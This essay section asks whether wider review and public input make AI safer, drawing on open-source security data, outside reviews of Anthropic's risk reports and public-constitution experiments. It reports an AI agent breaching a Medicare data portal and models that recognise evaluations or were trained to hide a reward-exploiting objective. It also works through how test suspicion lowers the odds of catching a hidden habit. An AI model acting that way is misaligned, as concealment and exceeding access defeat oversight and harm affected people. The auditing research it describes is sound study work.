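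### Fifteen thousand pages with mostly minor errors

Mathematicians' experience with the classification of finite simple groups is more encouraging. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Scientific American puts the full proof at some 15,000 pages (other counts are closer to 10,000), spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Hardly anyone could have checked all of it. Remmert and Waldecker discuss the roles that trust and consensus played in the effort in *Big mathematics*.

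That trust was sometimes misplaced. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, although one large case depended on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced it in 24 days. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. More than a hundred people, each relying on results they had not fully checked, had got an extremely long argument right in substance.

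But minor errors are much less harmful in a proof than in a security system. If one step of a proof is wrong but the theorem is still true, somebody can usually repair the step, and the error does no harm in the meantime. A program with one missing check may be easy to break into, because attackers look for the cases the programmer forgot. Most everyday faults in AI systems are more like errors in a proof. But if an AI had goals of its own and searched for ways around its restrictions, its makers would be in the programmer's position, and a mostly correct design might not be enough.

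### How long flaws survive in open code

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. But simulations based on their results suggested that ten randomly chosen developers would together find all seven about 80% of the time, and fifteen would about 95% of the time.

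This fits the simple model well. However, Edmundson and colleagues could only count flaws they knew about, so the experiment would not have detected a blind spot they shared with the reviewers. The developers were also paid to look for flaws, whereas most people who use open-source software never read its code.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long flaws last when reviewing is mostly optional. In large open-source projects, a vulnerability survived for about four years on average before somebody fixed it. The average was about two years for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which, with an average of four years, would leave 37% of the flaws unfixed after four years and 8%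 after ten. These are all flaws that somebody eventually found, so the real average may be longer.

AI developers release new models every few months, so four years is a long time in the field. If outsiders found flaws in AI systems at the same four-year rate, they would find only about 22% of those present at release within the first year.

Anyone can read the code of both Chromium and OpenSSL, so openness alone cannot explain why flaws lasted more than three times as long in OpenSSL. Google pays people to work on Chromium and rewards outsiders who report vulnerabilities. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer in 2014, when researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in its released code for two years. The age of the code probably matters too, but the difference suggests that a project needs people whose job is to look for flaws.

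Direct comparisons give little support to either openness or secrecy. Guido Schryen compared 17 open and closed software packages in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) and found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people disclosed vulnerabilities. How well developers fixed them seemed to depend more on each developer's policy than on whether the code was open. Disclosed flaws are an imperfect measure, though, since a closed product can contain many unreported ones.

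Having many builders can even add flaws. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) found that in one version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Complicated files probably have both more developers and more mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the extra developers caused the flaws. But when an open project gains reviewers, it usually gains builders too.

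Outsiders can't read a model's open weights as they would read code, so they mostly have to test what the model does. Researchers are getting better at interpreting parts of the model, though.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

An AI company that invites outside reviewers gets some of the benefits of openness without publishing its model weights. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented example, and shows that a few outsiders can notice important problems if they are given enough access.

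METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in the spring and criticised it partly because surveys asking people how much AI speeds up their work tend to be unreliable. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This omission turned out to be important, because that autumn METR found a large speed-up well before full automation.

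Anthropic had set a warning threshold at the point where AI doubled the pace of the company's research progress. In August it told the public that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of 2. But in the private version of the same report, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

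METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic later announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall pace.

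Anthropic's staff already had the figures and had written down the doubt, so METR's contribution here was mainly to tell the public. This is still valuable because outsiders can't respond to a problem if the published version leaves out the uncertainty, even if hundreds of people inside a company know about it.

The investigation also showed that many outsiders had missed evidence from unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation no longer worked once the scores of unreleased models were included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. More analysts with the same public scores could have made the same mistake.

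According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that an unusually large training run might account for part of the jump, and that the visible test scores would then fit a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic had left public. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the rest of the evidence. An economist who tested the claim with public data was convinced, to his own surprise, but most readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

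Reviewers also depend on the company for access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that they had worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. But reviewers who want to be invited back may soften their criticism without being asked, and readers would not see this.

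### What the public heard late

Outsiders also cannot examine incidents that nobody tells them about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

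During those months, d was zero for nearly everyone who might have learned from the incident. Other developers could not check whether their own agents would do the same thing, and other governments could not look for signs of similar breaches. More reviewers would help if a company had failed to notice an incident, but a legal duty to report would do more good if its staff had noticed and kept quiet.

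Faults sometimes last a long time in places that outsiders rarely see. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The company revealed this in its August risk report. Customers testing the public product would have had little chance of noticing, but an inspector with access to the company's internal systems could have compared the list of conversations with the list of those the classifiers had checked.

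Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing failure that it could probably have kept quiet. But if only companies that look for problems and admit them get bad publicity, other companies may decide to look for them less. Kokotajlo feared that a secret project would leave a few dozen people to judge whether its system was trustworthy. Even a company that publishes its failures usually decides when outsiders can start judging its system.

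### When a model suspects a test

Even reviewers with full access to a system could all miss the same errors if the system behaves differently during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

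A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way, so the 96% does not mean that it was hiding anything. But suppose a different model hid a dangerous habit whenever it suspected a test, and showed the habit in 1% of other cases. If it never suspected a test, a thousand test runs would almost certainly reveal the habit. If it suspected one 96% of the time, only about 40 of the thousand runs could reveal the habit, and the chance that none would is about 67% (0.9996^1000).

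More testers could run more tests, and 10,000 runs would reduce the chance of missing the error to about 2%. More runs would not help if the few in which the model did not suspect a test all involved harmless tasks, or if the next model suspected a test every time. Ten laboratories using similar tests would then all reach the same mistaken conclusion. They would do better to use different methods, such as examining the model's internal workings or watching what it does in ordinary use.

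Automated reviewers have a similar weakness. Models like Mythos Preview make it much easier to look for faults, and Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. But if most reviewers rely on the same two or three models, they may all miss whatever those models miss. A model may be especially bad at judging faults it shares with the system it reviews.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

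Researchers can test how well people review AI models by giving a model a fault and asking reviewers to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data discovered the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not.

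Four teams and one model are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that access matters a lot. Outsiders who download published weights usually don't get the training data, while an invited inspector can have both.

A larger experiment could compare a small team with a broad process. Organisers would plant different faults in perhaps fifty models and give every group the same deadline and total budget. A closed team of ten would search each model first. Separate groups of outsiders would then examine untouched copies, some with full access and some with only the published weights. The organisers would count the dangerous faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. They would also record whether the people who found a fault could persuade those with authority over the release to stop it.

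If outsiders with full access found many faults that the closed teams missed, but outsiders with only the weights did not, there would be a good case for outside inspection and a weak one for open release. If a varied group of thirty reviewers did no better than the ten insiders, the argument for adding reviewers would lose much of its support.

People would have to think of the planted faults first, so the experiment would be a weak test of whether reviewers find dangers that nobody has imagined. To study those, developers could keep a shared record of real faults, noting when each one appeared, who found it first, and when the developer told anyone else. If insiders had usually recorded serious faults months before outsiders found them, making companies report what they know would be more useful than recruiting more reviewers.

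## Whether a wider process gives an AI better values

Even if reviewers find every fault in an AI and it does exactly what its makers intend, it could still do great harm if its makers intend the wrong thing. An AI built by the slave owners of 1800 presumably would have. People who favour a broad process often hope to prevent this by letting many people decide what the AI should aim at.

### Three ways to find out what people want

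*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would do what humanity would want under better conditions. A person's "volition" is what they really want, even when they choose something else by mistake. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition.

The AI would try to work out what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people we would like to be. For example, Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred, yet sincerely believe that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If the wish would horrify Fred once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition.

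The AI would then act only where people's improved wishes agree. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

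The plan would count everyone's wishes without requiring anyone to be asked, so a team of twenty could carry it out in private and still claim to serve all of humanity. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an alignment website, the plan is far too complicated for a first advanced AI, though a project might agree on it for its second.

Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to expect people's improved wishes to agree, and thought programmers would have to make many subtle judgement calls to work out what those wishes were. They preferred a "blended volition", which people would create themselves through long discussions with others who hold very different views. One of their models was a method in which opponents imagine possible futures together in detail. It helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. Each party has to agree that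 the blend keeps enough of what matters most to them, which an average doesn't require.

Direct public input is simpler. Researchers ask people how an AI should behave, then combine the answers by counting votes or using some other formula.

### Who should hear the bad news?

Suppose a country is deciding whom a hospital's AI should tell when it discovers that a patient is dying. Forty percent of people want it to tell the patient. The other 60% want it to tell only the family, because they believe bad news makes patients die sooner. Suppose also that this belief is false, and that everyone who holds it would want the AI to tell the patient if they knew.

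A direct vote would have the AI tell only the family. A blend might have it ask all patients, before any tests, who should hear the results, so that patients who wanted the truth would get it and families could still protect relatives who wanted protection. Extrapolated volition would have the AI tell the patient even though most of the country still objected, because everyone would want the patient told if they knew the facts.

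Extrapolation does best here partly because the example includes the fact that settles the question. In a real dispute, the AI would have to work out which objections come from mistakes. If the majority really thought families have a duty to carry such burdens, learning the medical facts might not change their minds, and the AI might find no agreement to act on. The blend would still work fairly well, so it depends less on someone correctly judging why people disagree.

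But a blend protects only those who help make it. Goertzel and Pitt give the example of Bob Jones, who longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method would discard the wish because of Bob's aspiration. Goertzel's earlier "aggregated volition", which looked for a compact and consistent set of values close to those people already hold, would discard it because few people share it. A commenter on *A review of proposals toward safe AI* objected that aggregated volition would leave people's wishes for the death of outsiders unmodified. This is a serious problem wherever such hatred is common. Blending would help if the hated group took part and could refuse, but the Martians in the example are left out, and animals and future generations can't take part.

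### An untested theory of ethics

One of Wei Dai's objections in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* was that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The phrase echoes a warning to programmers not to invent their own encryption, because they are unlikely to notice its weaknesses.

Extrapolated volition depends on a theory of this kind. As Arbital explains it, asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of yourself would want. If that theory is wrong, an AI that follows it perfectly will still pursue the wrong thing.

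In 2023, Yudkowsky acknowledged a problem that supports Dai. Arbital had cited a model by Bostrom in which parties with different values bargain, and each can use its limited influence on whatever it cares about most. In the original version, if the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen party decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rule gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

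Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, an ordinary person has a 99% chance of heaven, worth +1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100. The average is −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. So the other 99% would rather give the cruel 1% all the world's resources, in return for a promise not to create hell, than let the bargaining fail.

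Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out extrapolated volition. He had published the basic proposal 19 years earlier, and a team that launched an AI in the meantime might have built in this error or a similar one.

The commenter who expected a CERN-like project to keep a small team's faults replied to Dai that such a project would also, "at best", be inventing its own metaethics. No project can avoid this problem. Even a council that only counts votes has to assume that everyone's vote should weigh the same, and to decide whether children or foreigners get one. Diplomats might also agree on wording vague enough for everyone to sign, which would leave the engineers to decide what it means.

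But a large public project would probably give someone like Cederborg more chances to object before launch. It could also choose values that people can revise later, though a small team could do this too. Dai's objection applies most strongly to any builder, large or small, who makes an untested theory permanent.

Dai had also argued, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, that competition between builders could spread simple values. Someone who only wants to maximise pleasure can use a new AI for that immediately. People whose values are hard to write down have to wait until they know how to pass them on, and may fall further behind with each new system. Dai thought only a single dominant power could prevent this. Christiano replied that values could drift with or without such a power, so he considered drift a mostly separate problem. If Dai is right, competition between many builders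 could make AI's values worse, even if involving more people in decisions would otherwise improve them.

### What happened when developers asked the public

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) created one with help from the public. They worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how the public can help govern technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were familiar with generative AI and roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region.

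The participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report crimes. They then used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. To score a statement, they multiplied the proportion of one group that agreed with it by the proportion of the other. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.45. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, a cutoff chosen to give 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

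The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test, and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

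As a partial test of safety, the researchers had people try to get harmful answers from the models and choose the better response. The model with Anthropic's constitution came out 22 Elo points ahead, which means people would prefer it about 53% of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the paper's summary treats the models as equivalent. The public's constitution therefore seems to have reduced bias, and perhaps made the model very slightly less harmless. But nobody measured how closely either model followed its principles, and according to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had still not investigated how closely models follow particular principles.

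OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political and sexual content and on criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

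A researcher and an AI model separately drafted changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, and an internal review decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also gave substantial support to political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. OpenAI postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

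The decision on tailored content was probably sensible, since participants compared answers to one prompt at a time and had little reason to consider the effect of ten million such messages. But it also shows how little power they had. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but so far the public has only advised the company, which makes the decisions. The study measured what people preferred, not whether the changes made a model safer.

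In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used data from the same participants to study why people preferred some answers to others. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. After the researchers removed unusable criteria, about 15,000 remained for 986 prompts. They published a full set, which includes conflicting criteria, and a core set of up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, intended to be compatible with each other.

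To check the criteria, they asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not train a model on the criteria, but they did use them to score five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. An internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest, which is mild evidence that people's preferences agree with ordinary safety. But Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better, and that the criteria may conflict with safety.

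All three experiments were about the everyday behaviour of chatbots. Even if everyone agrees that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, we still don't know what a much more capable system should do when its owner asks for help taking over a country.

### When the majority is wrong or inconsistent

When Gallup first asked Americans in 1958, 4% approved of marriages between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. Asking another million Americans in 1958 would only have measured the mistake more precisely. A small team at the time would probably have made the same mistake unless its members happened to come from the 4%, and there was no agreed way to pick such people. It would have been more useful to ask the couples affected, or people in countries with different customs, because they were more likely to notice the mistake.

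*OpenAI x DFT* describes an attempt to find wise values in a population through an OpenAI-funded trial with 500 Americans. The trial focused on divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks for advice about abortion. Looking for wise values might reduce errors that come from following the majority if people can recognise values wiser than their own, but they may also consider a value wise because it is familiar.

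*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public constitution involved a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues' scoring method reduced this, because a statement that one group disliked would usually fail. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. If 50 people in a group of 700 strongly object to a statement and everyone else in the group agrees, the group still counts as 93% in favour.

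The result also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 88% support in every group scores 0.77 and gets into the constitution if there are two groups, but scores 0.68 and is left out if there are three.

Even if everyone is consistent, combining their views can produce a contradiction. Suppose three equal groups vote on what an AI should do:

| | Should it answer every lawful question? | Is explaining how to pick a lock lawful? | Should it explain how to pick a lock? |
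|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | Yes | No | No |
| Third group | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Different majorities can want the AI to answer every lawful question, believe that a particular question is lawful, and not want the AI to answer it. Requiring a larger majority makes such contradictions rarer but doesn't rule them out. Ten principles that can't all be true together could each have 90% support if a different tenth of the population rejected each one.

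Something similar happened with the core criteria that Hitzig and colleagues published. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the AI should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It would be hard for an answer to fully satisfy both. Huang and colleagues likewise added each principle separately and left the trade-offs to the model, so its training may still decide the hardest cases even if thousands of votes go into the constitution.

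### Alignment through institutions

In *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield argues that developers are wrong to treat values as something they can collect from people's heads and put into a model. Hadfield, an economist who has taught law for decades, thinks people behave acceptably largely because they live among institutions. These include courts, legislatures, and everyday arguments, such as those about who left the milk out.

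She gives the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, it may knock the vase over, because nothing in its training involved vases. A human worker paid for each box would walk around the vase. The worker can imagine having to pay for the damage, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, even if the contract doesn't mention vases.

Hadfield therefore wants AI systems to be able to join an unfamiliar group and work out what its members approve of and punish. A fixed list of norms would go out of date, as norms about masks did during the Covid pandemic. A written constitution also needs institutions to settle what its vague phrases mean. She suggests citizen juries, in which ordinary people would judge whether an AI's behaviour was acceptable. A jury could at least decide how to handle the parent's question, where the criteria conflict.

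This is a good reason to doubt that any survey, however large, could be enough. But an AI that fits in with its society may also adopt that society's mistakes. In Virginia in 1958, interracial marriage was a crime, and an AI that learned from what people punished might have helped the police find interracial couples. Hadfield said the first priority was to align AI systems with human institutions, and left it to society to decide whether those systems should be allowed to change norms.

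A member of Hadfield's audience worried that AI would make institutions less dependent on people, and that institutions might then stop serving people. Hadfield answered that an AI can follow an institution's rules without voting or sitting on juries. She also conceded that companies have gained much political influence as legal persons, and that society has failed to control the most powerful ones. Her approach would work best if people kept control of the institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that control.

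### Does consent make AI safer?

Letting people refuse an AI is different from asking them what values it should have. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for both public support and a scientific consensus on safety. The consensus would be unnecessary if public support were enough to make superintelligence safe.

Requiring the public's consent to an AI project could help only if people were able to refuse, though it wouldn't make the developers more skilled. A surgeon who needs a patient's consent has to explain the risks, and the patient can ask for another opinion or leave. Similarly, AI developers who needed the public's consent would probably have to publish more of their test results, and doubters would have more time to examine them. Rival countries might also be less hostile to a project in which their own citizens had a say.

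Consent could also make things more dangerous. Voters might approve an unsafe system because they hoped it would cure their diseases, or reject a careful project while a careless one went ahead elsewhere. Public support is poor evidence that a system has no hidden faults, since most voters can't look for them. Consent mainly makes a project more legitimate, and makes it safer only if it leads to better scrutiny or a useful delay. Legitimacy still matters if everything goes well, because people who never agreed to the risk could fairly complain about being exposed to it.

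Extrapolated volition is not a substitute for consent. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that should settle the matter between humans, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions would apply to an AI, because humans are bad at working out what others deeply want and too eager to meddle in their lives. But humans would still decide to launch the AI, and if they did so while Fred protested, they would be in much the same position as the politician.

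Arbital suggests that people who expect to disagree about the answers could still agree on the method in advance, as two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass can agree to settle the question by experiment. If the public accepted extrapolated volition in this way, that would be a form of consent, though to a procedure whose results nobody could predict.

Participants in the public-input experiments were not asked for this kind of consent. Huang and colleagues told participants that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot, but participants could not stop anyone from building one. A government could hold a referendum on building superintelligence, but if its citizens voted yes, people in every other country would share the risk without having had a vote.
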